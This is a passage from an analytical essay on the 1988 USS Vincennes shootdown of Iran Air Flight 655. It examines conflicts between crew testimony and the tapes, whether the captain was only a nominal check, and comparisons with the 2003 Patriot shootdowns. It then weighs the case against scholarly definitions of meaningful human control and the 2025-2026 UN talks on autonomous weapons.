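| Operator on the military distress channel | 25 | 12,000 | 8,400 |
| Combat systems coordinator | 22 | 10,300 | 9,200 |
| Tactical information coordinator | 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
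| Air controller | 15 | 7,700 | 11,000 |
| Tactical information coordinator | 10 | 10,000 | 12,950 |
| Operator on the military distress channel | 10 | 7,800 | 12,950 |

The early figures are mostly too high and the late ones too low, so together they show a descent when the aircraft was climbing. This is hard to explain as random misreading, but it would be expected if belief in an attack had shaped what people perceived or later remembered.

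The main objection is that the doctors made their diagnosis after the fact and could not tell these two possibilities apart. By then everyone knew the aircraft was an airliner, and the witnesses had had days to talk to each other.

The operator who remembered the aircraft at 12,000 feet at 25 miles, then descending, was clearly misremembering. By his own account, he had been broadcasting the warnings on the military distress channel, and the recordings of that channel give altitudes of 7,000 feet at 0651Z and 9,000 feet at 0652Z, which matched the system. He also remembered giving speeds about 100 knots lower than those on the civil channel, but at 0651Z the warnings on the two channels gave 353 and 350 knots. If he read out those figures, he had the right data in front of him and later misremembered it. Scenario fulfilment may still describe what happened to the coordinator, but this operator's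 testimony is not evidence that anyone misperceived the aircraft at the time.

The timing is also hard for the theory to explain. According to Crist, the coordinator was convinced from about 0650Z that the contact was an F-14, but the ranges and altitudes reaching the captain over the internal circuit stayed correct for more than three minutes afterwards. A supporter can answer that nobody expected an attacker to dive until it was close. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because the theory can then explain both the correct reports and the false ones.

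Other explanations do not require unconscious distortion. Fogarty suggested, for example, that the coordinator confused range with altitude. Scenario fulfilment and the lack of corrective feedback that Dotterway emphasised could also both have contributed, because an expectation lasts longer when nothing corrects it.

Crowe wrote that the investigation had failed to reconcile the data with the belief that the aircraft was descending. He endorsed the report without offering his own explanation.

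### Where the testimony and the tapes conflict

The timing of the first false report is uncertain. The coordinator testified that he reported the aircraft descending at 11 miles, possibly at ten, and at nine. On the tapes, the airliner passed 11 miles a few seconds after Rogers turned the key at 0654:05Z. Crowe estimated that the first report came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, which would put the aircraft at about 14 miles. Crist wrote that, within the final minute and 40 seconds, the adviser told Rogers of a rapid descent. The ship's recorded warnings still gave rising altitudes when that period began. The coordinator may have misremembered the range. A recording of the internal circuit would settle the question, but Rogers told Dotterway that none existed.

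The transponder code is also in dispute. The identification supervisor and at least two others remembered a Mode III code of 6675, and the ship's message that afternoon repeated it. The airliner's code was 6760. Fogarty attributed the difference to imperfect recall, but three people are unlikely to have come up with the same wrong number independently. They may have picked it up from one man's misreading or from talk after the shootdown. The air controller said he had written 6675 on his console, beside the Mode II code, shortly before the missiles struck. That would show that the mistake was made before the shootdown, but his timing is doubtful because he also remembered writing down an altitude of 7,800 feet at the moment of impact, and the airliner did not fall to that height until about half a minute later.

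The adviser remembered the aircraft veering towards the Montgomery after Rogers ordered the crew to turn a fire-control radar on it. Fogarty listed this apparent turn among the main reasons for the decision to fire. But the airliner did not turn; its recorded course stayed between 209 and 211 degrees from the time of the order until the missiles hit. The crew also did not carry out the order straight away. The missile supervisor kept requesting a radar, but the system rejected the requests because nobody had completed the authorisation, and it assigned a radar to the airliner only after Rogers had turned the key.

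## Whether the captain was only a nominal check

By the time Captain Rogers heard about the aircraft, his crew had already decided what it was. Singer concluded that the people aboard had "only veto power" and were unwilling to use it. That would make the captain a nominal check, meaning someone who has formal power to stop a process but lacks the means to use it.

A person who must approve a decision is a real check on it only if they have time to consider it, relevant information that comes partly from an independent source, and the authority to refuse. Different information must also be able to change their decision. For example, a bank manager who countersigns loans is not a real check if all her figures come from the salesman who wants the loan approved, or if no figure would make her refuse. Each condition can be met in part, so a captain may have complete authority but only thirty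 seconds to decide.

Writers on automation usually apply the idea of a nominal check to a person supervising a machine. Rogers, however, was checking a recommendation from his air-warfare adviser, who was relying on other sailors. Even if Rogers was only a nominal check, a computer had not necessarily taken over his decision.

### Authority and the pause at 20 miles

Rogers had the authority to refuse, and his adviser had no power to release weapons. The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report contains no computer output that recommended an attack. The closest is a prompt for an operator to select a weapon, which appeared only after he had begun the procedure by hand.

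Rogers also used his authority when he declined the adviser's request to engage the aircraft at 20 miles. He already had Rear Admiral Less's approval, so a captain who merely endorsed recommendations would have fired then. The airliner was covering more than six miles a minute, and waiting gave Rogers about another minute and a half.

The captain gained little from the delay. He had waited at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. It never detected any, but he decided to fire at ten miles anyway. When he later listed his reasons, he noted that an F-14 pilot could fly with his radar off. Waiting for emissions was unlikely to settle the matter, because the airliner's weather radar had a narrow beam and the aircraft's climbing angle made it hard for the ship's equipment to detect.

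Standing orders in the Gulf included the instruction "Do not stop after just one step" and listed other ways to test a silent aircraft: locking on with a fire-control radar, turning the ship to bring its weapons to bear, firing flares, flashing searchlights, training the guns and firing warning shots. Rogers ordered the first, but his crew did not lock on before he turned the firing key. Flares and searchlights would probably have achieved little, since the airliner was still more than ten miles away and the estimated visibility that morning was eight to ten miles.

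### The buttons and the key

The tapes show how many human actions the launch required.

| Time (Z) | Person | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0652 | Missile supervisor | Requests a guidance radar 13 times | No radar, because nobody has authorised it |
| 0652 | Anti-air warfare coordinator | Presses "ASSIGN" to begin the authorisation | Authorisation incomplete |
| 0653 | Missile supervisor | Requests a radar 10 more times | No radar |
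| 0653 | Anti-air warfare coordinator | Presses "ENGAGE", "ASSIGN" and "ENGAGE" | The system keeps telling him to select a weapon |
| 0654, before the key | Anti-air warfare coordinator | Presses "ENGAGE" twice more | The same message |
| 0654:05 | Rogers | Turns the firing key | Alerts about the launchers |
| 0654:08 | Anti-air warfare coordinator | Presses "STANDARD MISSILE" | The system sends the order |
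| Between 0654:08 and 0654:19 | Missile supervisor | Requests a radar for the 24th time | The system assigns one |
| Between 0654:08 and 0654:19 | Missile supervisor | Asks the coordinator to confirm the order aloud | The coordinator confirms it |
| 0654:19 | Missile supervisor | Presses "FIRING AUTHORIZE" | First missile launches at 0654:22 |

After Rogers turned the key, two other men had to act during the next 17 seconds for the missiles to launch. Either man could have delayed the launch by doing nothing.

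This is good evidence that the ship did not fire by itself. But the extra steps involved no further judgement about the aircraft. The coordinator's repeated attempts to press "ENGAGE" suggest that he was trying to carry out the engagement and had forgotten the procedure. He had not completed the Navy's qualification for his post. The missile supervisor stopped to ask whether he had understood the order, not whether the target was hostile.

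### The time he had

The three senior officers measured Rogers's decision time differently. Fogarty counted about three minutes and 40 seconds between Rogers's first awareness of a possible threat and his decision. Crist wrote "some four minutes", and Crowe wrote less than five.

Subtracting Fogarty's figure from the time of the key turn gives a starting point of about 0650:25Z, shortly after the identification supervisor had announced a possible F-14. This fits Crist's account, in which the adviser first told Rogers that an F-14 was approaching and not answering challenges. Rogers therefore had no chance to watch the contact and form his own view before hearing it identified as an F-14.

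Crist thought the real decision window was even shorter, less than a minute, as the aircraft came within about ten miles. That deadline came from the weapons on both sides. Rogers believed his missiles were less likely to hit a target inside ten miles. Crowe added that a captain needed room for a second shot and wanted to stay out of range of the Maverick, a television-guided missile that Iran had in large numbers. The Maverick could reach 13 miles, so the ship was already within its range at launch.

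The ship's closeness to the airfield also limited the captain's time to decide. The airliner took off 47 miles from the ship, and no radar could have detected it in flight any earlier. Crowe wrote that the long range of Aegis normally gives a crew time to gather data, but that operating close to an airfield can severely reduce this advantage. Fogarty wrote more broadly that naval weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". On this view, a captain may have to decide about a target before anyone can identify it, whether or not a computer is advising him.

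Rogers also had to divide his attention during those minutes. Fogarty called the gunboats the "wolf closest to the sled", and Crist wrote that for the last three minutes Rogers was preoccupied with them and with the jammed gun. The tactical action officer, the only other person who could release weapons, was directing the fight against the boats. Both men with the authority to refuse were mainly occupied with something else, and the men following the aircraft did not have that authority. This division of work is the best evidence that the check was nominal. Crist defended Rogers, who believed that the boats were the more immediate danger and that he could count on his adviser to keep him informed.

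### One adviser and one interruption

Almost everything Rogers learned about the aircraft came through that adviser, who trusted his colleagues' reports. Crist thought the weakness was partly the inexperienced anti-air warfare coordinator, one level below the adviser. He wrote that putting the coordinator in that post "denied a double check" on reports from the air-warfare consoles.

Independent information was scarce outside the ship too. The carrier Forrestal had launched an early-warning aircraft at 0647Z, and its crew joined the data link, but they never detected the airliner with their own equipment. The Montgomery's radar never picked it up either, and no fighter was close enough to identify it by sight. The remaining possible source was the Sides, where one witness remembered growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft at about 0653Z. The report does not record anyone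 passing this on to Rogers.

The aircraft's silence on the military distress channel could not show whether it was a fighter or an airliner, though its failure to reply seemed to be independent evidence because it came from the aircraft itself. Ships arriving in the Gulf had been briefed that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer on that channel. Silence on the civil channel was more informative, although Fogarty found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

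The captain did hear one correct doubt, an officer's call of "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). The officer remembered seeing the aircraft climb slowly through 8,000 to 9,000 feet. The airliner was at those altitudes shortly before 0652Z, so if the officer remembered them correctly, Rogers heard the call about two minutes before turning the key, and before the aircraft came within 20 miles.

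Rogers's raised hand showed that he had heard. The timeline does not record him asking why the officer thought so, or telling the adviser to check the altitude. He did hold fire soon afterwards, and the warning may have contributed, but Crist gave only the missing radar emissions as the reason. The interruption shows that someone aboard was willing to question the identification, but also that a challenge achieves little if nobody has to answer it. Crowe recommended that ships operating near airliners formalise how they designate targets. A formal procedure could have required someone to say whether the aircraft was climbing before the captain went further.

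Rear Admiral Less fits the description of a nominal check better than Rogers does. The adviser asked for his agreement, so he had a chance to refuse. But without a usable data link, he could not verify the ship's information in the time available. Airline timetables were in his flagship's operations office but were not plotted in the room where he was working. Less later gave three reasons for agreeing: the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14, it had reported the aircraft as inbound, and he had told the ship to warn it. The first two were reports from the ship whose request he was judging, and the third was his own instruction. However, the rules of engagement did not require Rogers to get Less's approval.

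### Whether correct information would have changed the decision

Crowe examined each of the crew's errors and doubted that any had been decisive. In his view, the "assumed hostile" label would have remained even without the F-14 report, and neither a civil transponder code nor a position in an air corridor could rule out the aircraft as a threat. He also considered an aircraft nine miles away and above 13,000 feet still low enough to attack the ship.

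Crowe then listed problems that Rogers could neither control nor discount. The ship was fighting the boats, and time was short. The aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship, gave off no identifiable signals and did not answer. Crowe thought Rogers was entitled to connect the aircraft with the boats "until proved otherwise", and wrote that this proof never came.

Standing orders gave this argument some support. A 1986 supplement to the rules of engagement called a terrorist or suicide attack the most serious threat. It warned that the attacker would probably appear to behave normally until the last moment, and included non-military aircraft among the examples. Fogarty listed a possible suicide attack among the main grounds for Rogers's decision, though it is not among the reasons Rogers recalled. A captain who took the warning literally could never clear an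 aircraft by its behaviour, because a disguised attacker would also climb steadily and transmit a civil code.

In practice, commanders did not apply it so literally. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in a single week that July. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, only two of them to commercial flights. Crews must have routinely accepted ordinary signs of civil traffic, which suggests that better information about Flight 655 could have changed the outcome.

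Crist disagreed with Crowe about the importance of the altitude reports. He wrote that the false reports of descent that the adviser relayed had "a direct bearing on the decision to fire", and that the last of them "may have been pivotal". He did not blame Rogers, whose decision he considered correct given what the crew had told him.

The timing is compatible with both views. The ship had announced its intention to fire at 0651Z, when the altitude reports reaching the captain were still correct, so the decision was already forming, as Crowe thought. Yet Rogers held fire at 20 miles, then fired within about half a minute of hearing reports that the aircraft was descending. Those reports arrived just as the aircraft was approaching the ten-mile deadline, so either the reported descent or the deadline could have prompted him, and a single engagement cannot show which. Rogers testified that the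 descent was one piece of information among many.

Crowe considered each error separately, which weakens his argument because Rogers faced them together. Of the 16 indicators Rogers recalled, the tapes contradict three: the descent, the Mode II code and the supposed manoeuvre into an attack position. A fourth, that the aircraft was on a constant bearing, was true only at first. A constant bearing with falling range indicates a collision course, but the aircraft's recorded bearing from the ship changed from 25 degrees at 0650Z to 18 degrees at 0653Z and 10 degrees at launch. On those figures, the airliner was no longer flying straight at the ship and would have passed roughly three miles away, though that distance would not have reassured a captain who feared a guided missile.

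Without those four indicators, Rogers knew that the aircraft was silent, fairly low, somewhat off the centreline of its route, gaining a little speed and emitting no radar signals. An airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas could match all of that. The other indicators concerned intelligence warnings, past Iranian behaviour, what an F-14 could do, and the limits of the ship's own weapons and view. Even if Crowe is right that correcting any one error would have changed nothing, he may be wrong about correcting them all. Fogarty's remark that Rogers "might not have engaged" on the combat system's data alone is more persuasive because it covers all the corrections together.

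If Crowe was right, the false label, the stray code and the lack of an altitude indicator on the large screens made little difference. The shootdown would then be weak evidence about trusting machines, disregarding them or designing their displays. Rogers would also have been close to a nominal check, since nothing his crew could have read from a console would have stopped him. But that would have been because of the standing orders, the gunfight and the nearby airfield rather than because he deferred to a computer.

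If Crist was right, Rogers was responding to information, and his check failed because a crucial part of that information was false and he had no second source. That makes the altitude display and the chain of spoken reports much more important. Crist's account also supports the view that the correct machine data could have prevented the shootdown if anyone had used it. It gives little support to Singer's view, because a person reported that the aircraft was descending while the computer correctly showed it climbing. The evidence leans towards Crist's account, which makes Rogers a weak check rather than a nominal one.

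### The mode Aegis was in

Singer claimed that Aegis was in semi-automatic mode, which he called its least autonomous setting. This is plausible, but he gave no source for it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also describes manual operation.

The U.S. Department of Defense report does not name the mode. Its section on the rules loaded into the computers has six numbered paragraphs, and censors blacked out the first completely. The readable paragraphs cover transponder queries, identification, alerts and radar settings. Several cite an exhibit titled "Weapons Doctrine", so the missing paragraph may have contained rules for firing. The published text does not show whether it did, or whether any such rules were active.

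The button record is better evidence. A system firing by itself would not have repeatedly prompted the coordinator to select a weapon, or rejected 23 requests for a radar because nobody had authorised one. The crew were therefore handling this aircraft by hand, which is consistent with Singer's semi-automatic mode but does not establish how the whole system was set. The computers could have held automatic rules for a different kind of target, such as a fast, low missile, and those rules would not have shown up in the record of engaging a climbing airliner.

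The report records that Mount 21, one of the ship's two close-in guns, was in "AAW AUTO" mode, where AAW stands for anti-air warfare. These guns are a last defence against missiles and aircraft. Mount 21 had "hold fire" on, the other gun was out of order, and neither fired at the airliner. The "AAW AUTO" entry might mislead a reader looking for the mode, because a close-in gun's setting does not show how the crew launched the two missiles.

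### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot cases fit the idea of a nominal check better. Early in the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Hawley, who wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), was an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and other Army air defences. The report's publisher, the think tank Center for a New American Security, described Patriot as highly automated and attributed the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

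Singer says that in these cases the machine made the false identification and left its operators a few seconds to decide. An operator in that position may have full authority to refuse, but he has little time, and the display he would use to check the classification is part of the system that produced it. The Army also taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, which would have made them even less likely to refuse.

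| Condition | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Who identified the target | Crew members | The system |
| Time for the decision | About four minutes from first awareness, under one at the end | A few seconds, by Singer's account |
| What the machine had right | Altitude, speed, course and civil code | Not the type of target |
| What a sceptical operator needed | To check his colleagues against the machine | To check the machine against another source |

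Teaching crews to doubt their computers might have saved the Tornado and the F-18. On the Vincennes, the same advice could have done harm, because the computer had the best evidence that the aircraft was climbing. The Georgetown brief describes the Army as trusting automation and the Navy as preferring human judgement, but neither approach prevented a mistaken shootdown.

The contrast between the two cases is less clear if human failures contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, because the false classification then cannot fully explain them. Drone Wars ends its chapter on Flight 655, the Patriot cases and other shootdowns with a summary of challenges "inherent to human-machine interaction". Grouping these cases together is reasonable if the subject is how operators come to accept a false identification under pressure.

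## Meaningful human control: what the case supports in the weapons debate

A captain with full authority to refuse can still fire on an airliner. Diplomats and campaigners who want to limit autonomous weapons have therefore looked for a standard that requires more than a person who can veto an attack. Many of them call it meaningful human control, the idea that people must control the use of force in practice and not only formally. According to Drone Wars, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 paper on British policy.

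The phrase left open what makes control meaningful, and scholars have since given several answers.

### Four tests of control

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), which Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36, begins with two arrangements that they thought almost anyone would reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding the situation. To rule out both, Roff and Moyes required predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

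The shootdown meets much of Roff and Moyes's test for meaningful human control. The missiles went where the crew sent them, Rogers had time to hold fire and once did, and everyone knew who was in command. But Rogers did not have accurate information. Roff and Moyes wanted the person using the weapon to understand what he was doing. Rogers believed he was shooting at a descending fighter, so by their test he did not have meaningful control, even though the correct altitude was available in the ship's computers.

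*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility to set two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

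Rogers satisfies the tracing condition, since he knew what his missiles would do and that he would answer for them. Tracking is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as the system. The hardware alone tracked the captain's intentions well and destroyed the aircraft he had chosen. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include people and institutions in the system. That larger system failed to track the Navy's reasons for not shooting at airliners, because the ship fired on one.

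US crews in the Gulf usually responded to signs of civil traffic, but the Vincennes stopped doing so during a gunfight close to an airfield. A single failure does not prove that a system cannot respond to reasons, so it is fairer to say that tracking failed in those conditions than that the ship never had it.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, instead set out three roles for the human. The human should act as a fail-safe who stops a malfunction from harming civilians, be someone the law can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about life and death.

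People filled the last two of these roles on 3 July. The fail-safe role hardly arose, because the weapon did not malfunction. People made the mistake, and the machine's altitude figures were the closest thing to a safeguard against it. The shootdown therefore passes this test, unless the fail-safe role includes catching human errors.

The Drone Wars study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts sets out three conditions for control over a specific attack. Operators must understand how the targeting system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's targeting decisions instead of over-trusting them. They should also be able to abort. The Vincennes crew could abort, but their knowledge of the system was patchy, as the identification supervisor's trouble with the range gate suggests, and they misunderstood the situation. The machine made no targeting decision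 for them to scrutinise.

| Test | Met | Not met | Meaningful control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Reliable weapon, chance to intervene, known commander | Accurate information for the person deciding | No |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracing | Tracking, if the system includes the crew | No |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Legal responsibility, moral agency | Nothing, unless the fail-safe must also catch human error | Yes |
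| Drone Wars | Power to abort | Understanding of the situation, and partly of the system | No |

The answers differ because the definitions are meant to prevent different dangers. Amoroso and Tamburrini feared that machines would take over tasks that people ought to do, and on the Vincennes people did those tasks. The other tests also require the decision to be based on the facts. That requirement is sensible, but it has little to do with autonomy. A gunner in 1943 who fired at a friendly bomber in cloud would fail these tests for the same reason as Rogers, though one could equally say that he had control of his gun and made a terrible mistake with it.

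Anyone who cites the Vincennes as a loss of meaningful human control therefore assumes a demanding definition of the term, and the case cannot show that this definition is right.

### Whether air defence has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argued that decades of automated air defence have made human control less meaningful, and that states have quietly come to accept this. They began by cataloguing 28 air defence systems from around the world to document how militaries have delegated parts of the targeting process to machines. Few people would dispute that this delegation has happened, and Aegis already handled some of the process in 1988.

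They then argued that delegation turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The Vincennes is poor evidence for this because its crew did most of the work by hand and had too much to do. The Patriot crews of 2003, who had seconds to respond to the system's classification, fit the description much better.

Bode and Watts argue that the way militaries operate these systems creates a norm, meaning a shared understanding of what is appropriate. In their account, the norm forms without anyone announcing it, because militaries respond to failures by changing tactics and do not reconsider whether to keep automating.

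One objection is that silence is weak evidence of approval. A navy may keep an automated defence because it knows no other way to stop a fast missile, while disliking how little its crews can do. The response to the shootdown can also support either side. The promised changes to displays and standing orders suggest that officials thought something had gone wrong. But nobody in the investigation proposed changing the basic arrangement, in which one busy officer had a few minutes to approve an attack based on other people's reports, and the Pentagon found that no one had been negligent. Bode and Watts could fairly count that as acceptance.

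They concluded that the norm undercuts the UN talks on autonomous weapons, because negotiators may adopt a high standard of human control when militaries have already settled on a low one in practice. This conclusion needs evidence that governments take air defence as a model for other weapons. That is plausible, since governments often treat existing defensive systems as unproblematic, but the 1988 shootdown cannot show it.

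The Vincennes case illustrates this argument but does not establish it. The catalogue and the Patriot case support it more strongly. All four of the study's cases are failures (the others are the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020), and failures are a poor guide to what operators ordinarily do. A study that followed one system through several versions and recorded what its crews did on uneventful days would test the claim about a falling standard more directly.

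### Arkin: machines that might misperceive less

The roboticist Ronald Arkin drew almost the opposite lesson. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he did not think the robots of his day could. He proposed software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement and block any that broke them.

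Arkin's argument starts from the human tendency to misperceive under stress. One of his examples, taken from the political scientist Scott Sagan, was scenario fulfilment, which Arkin said was believed to have contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. That diagnosis was only tentative, but the general point about stress is well supported and does not depend on it.

He then argued that a machine would avoid these failings because it feels no fear, can combine information from many sources quickly, and need not protect itself, so it can wait when a person would shoot. The tapes partly support this argument. A program that used only the system's own track file would have registered that the aircraft was climbing and had sent a civilian transponder reply.

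It would still have had to decide what those facts meant, since neither ruled out a fighter. Someone would have had to write a rule for a silent aircraft that had taken off from a shared military airfield and was heading for a ship in a gunfight. If naval officers had written that rule from the orders then in force, the program would have started by presuming the aircraft hostile. Rogers held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, the range at which a machine carrying out the ship's announced plan would have fired.

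The point about self-preservation also applies poorly to the Vincennes. An unmanned vehicle can be hit without endangering a crew, but the ship had hundreds of people aboard, and a program defending them would have faced the same deadline as the captain.

Arkin concluded that there is a moral case for using machines if they can reduce unlawful killing. But he compared the machine with people as they perform in battle, and a navy can also give people better equipment. An indicator on the large screen to show that the aircraft was climbing would have used what the computer did well and left the decision with Rogers.

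The shootdown supports a small part of Arkin's argument, because a machine had correct data while trained people got it wrong, but it does not show that a machine would have judged better. Experiments in which crews and programs face the same simulated contacts would give him better evidence than any accident, since researchers could count the errors of both.

### Cummings: certification before use

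Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, also doubted that people do well in such moments, but reached a different conclusion. Her *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), published in Technology and Society, calls meaningful human control ill-defined and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

Her argument begins with the moment of attack, when time pressure, stress and too much information make mistakes likely. She wrote that asking for a decision then is therefore "very far from meaningful human control". Even an attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act. That delay did not matter on the Vincennes, where the crew had minutes, but the rest of her description fits Rogers well. The main evidence against her is the pause at 20 miles, which shows that a person can still exercise judgement under those conditions, although Rogers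 learned little from the wait.

Cummings thought that people exercise more meaningful control when they decide beforehand what to attack and under what conditions. One of her two cases was the May 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in which a US aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb that killed three journalists. Intelligence officers had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. In the other, in April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters into the area, but the controller talking to the F-15 pilots from the same aircraft did not know this.

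The embassy case supports both sides of the argument. The planners had time, staff and a review process, and they still chose the wrong building. Cummings acknowledged the mistake and replied that the line of accountability was clear. Clear accountability is useful after the event, but it did not help the people in the embassy. The Vincennes fits her claim about early decisions fairly well, since officers had ordered the "assumed enemy" label and Rogers had arranged his watch team long before the airliner took off, but it also shows that early decisions can be bad.

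She wanted two levels of certification. A senior person would certify that a target was legitimate, and under what conditions. Makers and armed forces would have to prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people in similar circumstances. She also wanted to end US weapons makers' protection from liability for accidents their products cause in battle.

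Aegis shows that the value of certification would depend heavily on the tests. Its trials had been artificial, but the equipment worked on 3 July. A certificate for the radar and computers alone would probably have been granted, and it would have been accurate, but the crew would still have shot down the airliner. To catch the problem, testers would have had to certify the ship and crew together, in crowded airspace, with the crew distracted by a second fight. Cummings herself wrote that engineers did not yet know how to predict the errors of systems that learn from data.

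Her standard of doing better than people also doesn't specify which people. A program might do better than the Vincennes crew but worse than the captain of the Sides, who judged the same contact harmless.

Cummings did not think autonomous weapons were ready for a target like Flight 655. In 2019 she wanted to limit them to fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges and buildings, and have people keep identifying moving targets because computer vision was too unreliable. The Vincennes case therefore supports her doubts about human decisions under pressure but does not support replacing the crew. The Patriot shootdowns would make a better case for certification because the system itself misclassified the aircraft, and a realistic test might have exposed the fault. The Black Hawk case is a better example of human misperception because the pilots had no combat system like Aegis giving them the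 correct answer.

### A weapon that people fired

One objection to all of these arguments is that the Vincennes is the wrong kind of weapon. Its crew chose the target and fired the missiles, whereas the debate is about weapons that select their own targets.

The complaint is right that the shootdown provides no evidence about how well machines select targets. The case also does not raise the worry that nobody could be held responsible for what a machine did, because Rogers gave the order. Nor can it support a claim that human control is useless. At most, it shows that having a person decide is not enough to prevent a disaster, and human control could still be necessary.

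But the line between the two sorts of weapon is less clear than the complaint assumes. The latest international definition, which Aurel Sari discusses in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. Sari points out that a test of capability is broad. If Singer's description of the automatic modes is right, Aegis might have met the definition in 1988, even though the crew were working by hand that day.

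The order to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy is the case's closest link to autonomous weapons. A person who sets a target profile for an autonomous weapon also decides in advance what will count as suspicious. On the Vincennes, a sailor called out "possible COMAIR", and Rogers could have listened. An autonomous weapon following the same rule would have had nobody to interrupt it. The case is useful as a warning about rules written in advance, whether a person or a machine fires the missile.

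### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts specific weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on elements for a possible new instrument.

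GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide it, states were to keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, have a human assess the legal obligations, limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure that people could deactivate the weapons in time. Other paragraphs asked states to reduce automation bias as far as possible, train personnel and provide understandable interfaces between people and machines.

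The draft's main provisions on control would have made little difference on the Vincennes, because the ship had a clear chain of command and Captain Rogers considered whether the rules allowed him to fire. The line on interfaces is more relevant, since the ship's large screens could not show that an aircraft was climbing. The line on automation bias would have applied at most to the stray Mode II code. None of the measures dealt with the most damaging problem, that Rogers had no second source to check what his crew told him.

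The campaign group Article 36 (2025) and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, both called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. Article 36 warned that it could leave people making decisions in name only. It also complained that an earlier draft had combined automation bias with bias against groups of people, which is a separate matter.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought the next draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted to strengthen it. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC argued that such objects are less likely to turn out to be civilian when the weapon strikes. That is reasonable, but the Vincennes case shows a limit to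 the safeguard. The crew believed they were firing at an F-14, which is military by nature and therefore the kind of target the rule would permit.

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates on 3 September that he would take the paragraphs on the human role into informal talks that evening. The group adopted its report the next day, and 128 countries agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

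The adopted text still requires human involvement but omits much of the earlier detail. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it affirms human control and judgement but drops the references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text therefore moved away from Roff and Moyes's definition, which included predictable, reliable and transparent technology. In the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

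It is less clear whether the reference to automation bias stayed in the text. On 3 September Armenia's delegate welcomed safeguards "concerning reliability and bias" in the revised draft, but did not say which bias he meant. When the chair presented the adopted report a week later, he mentioned only a broad range of measures to reduce risk. The December wording should therefore not be quoted as agreed text.

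The order of the words also changed. The chair and Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" when they described the final report. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to attach "human" to both nouns. Without "human" before "control", a state could argue that the control need not be human. Türkiye's delegate made a weaker version of this argument, saying in remarks transcribed by the United Nations that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia's delegate accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own form. Both positions are compatible with the low standard that Bode and Watts described, although neither delegate mentioned air defence.

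The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Løvold (2026), who wants a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". In the early hours of 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding.

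At the end of 2026, no treaty defines or requires meaningful human control, and negotiations on one have not begun. Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules would have to seek them elsewhere. One option is the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 1 December 2025, it passed its third resolution on the subject in three years, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

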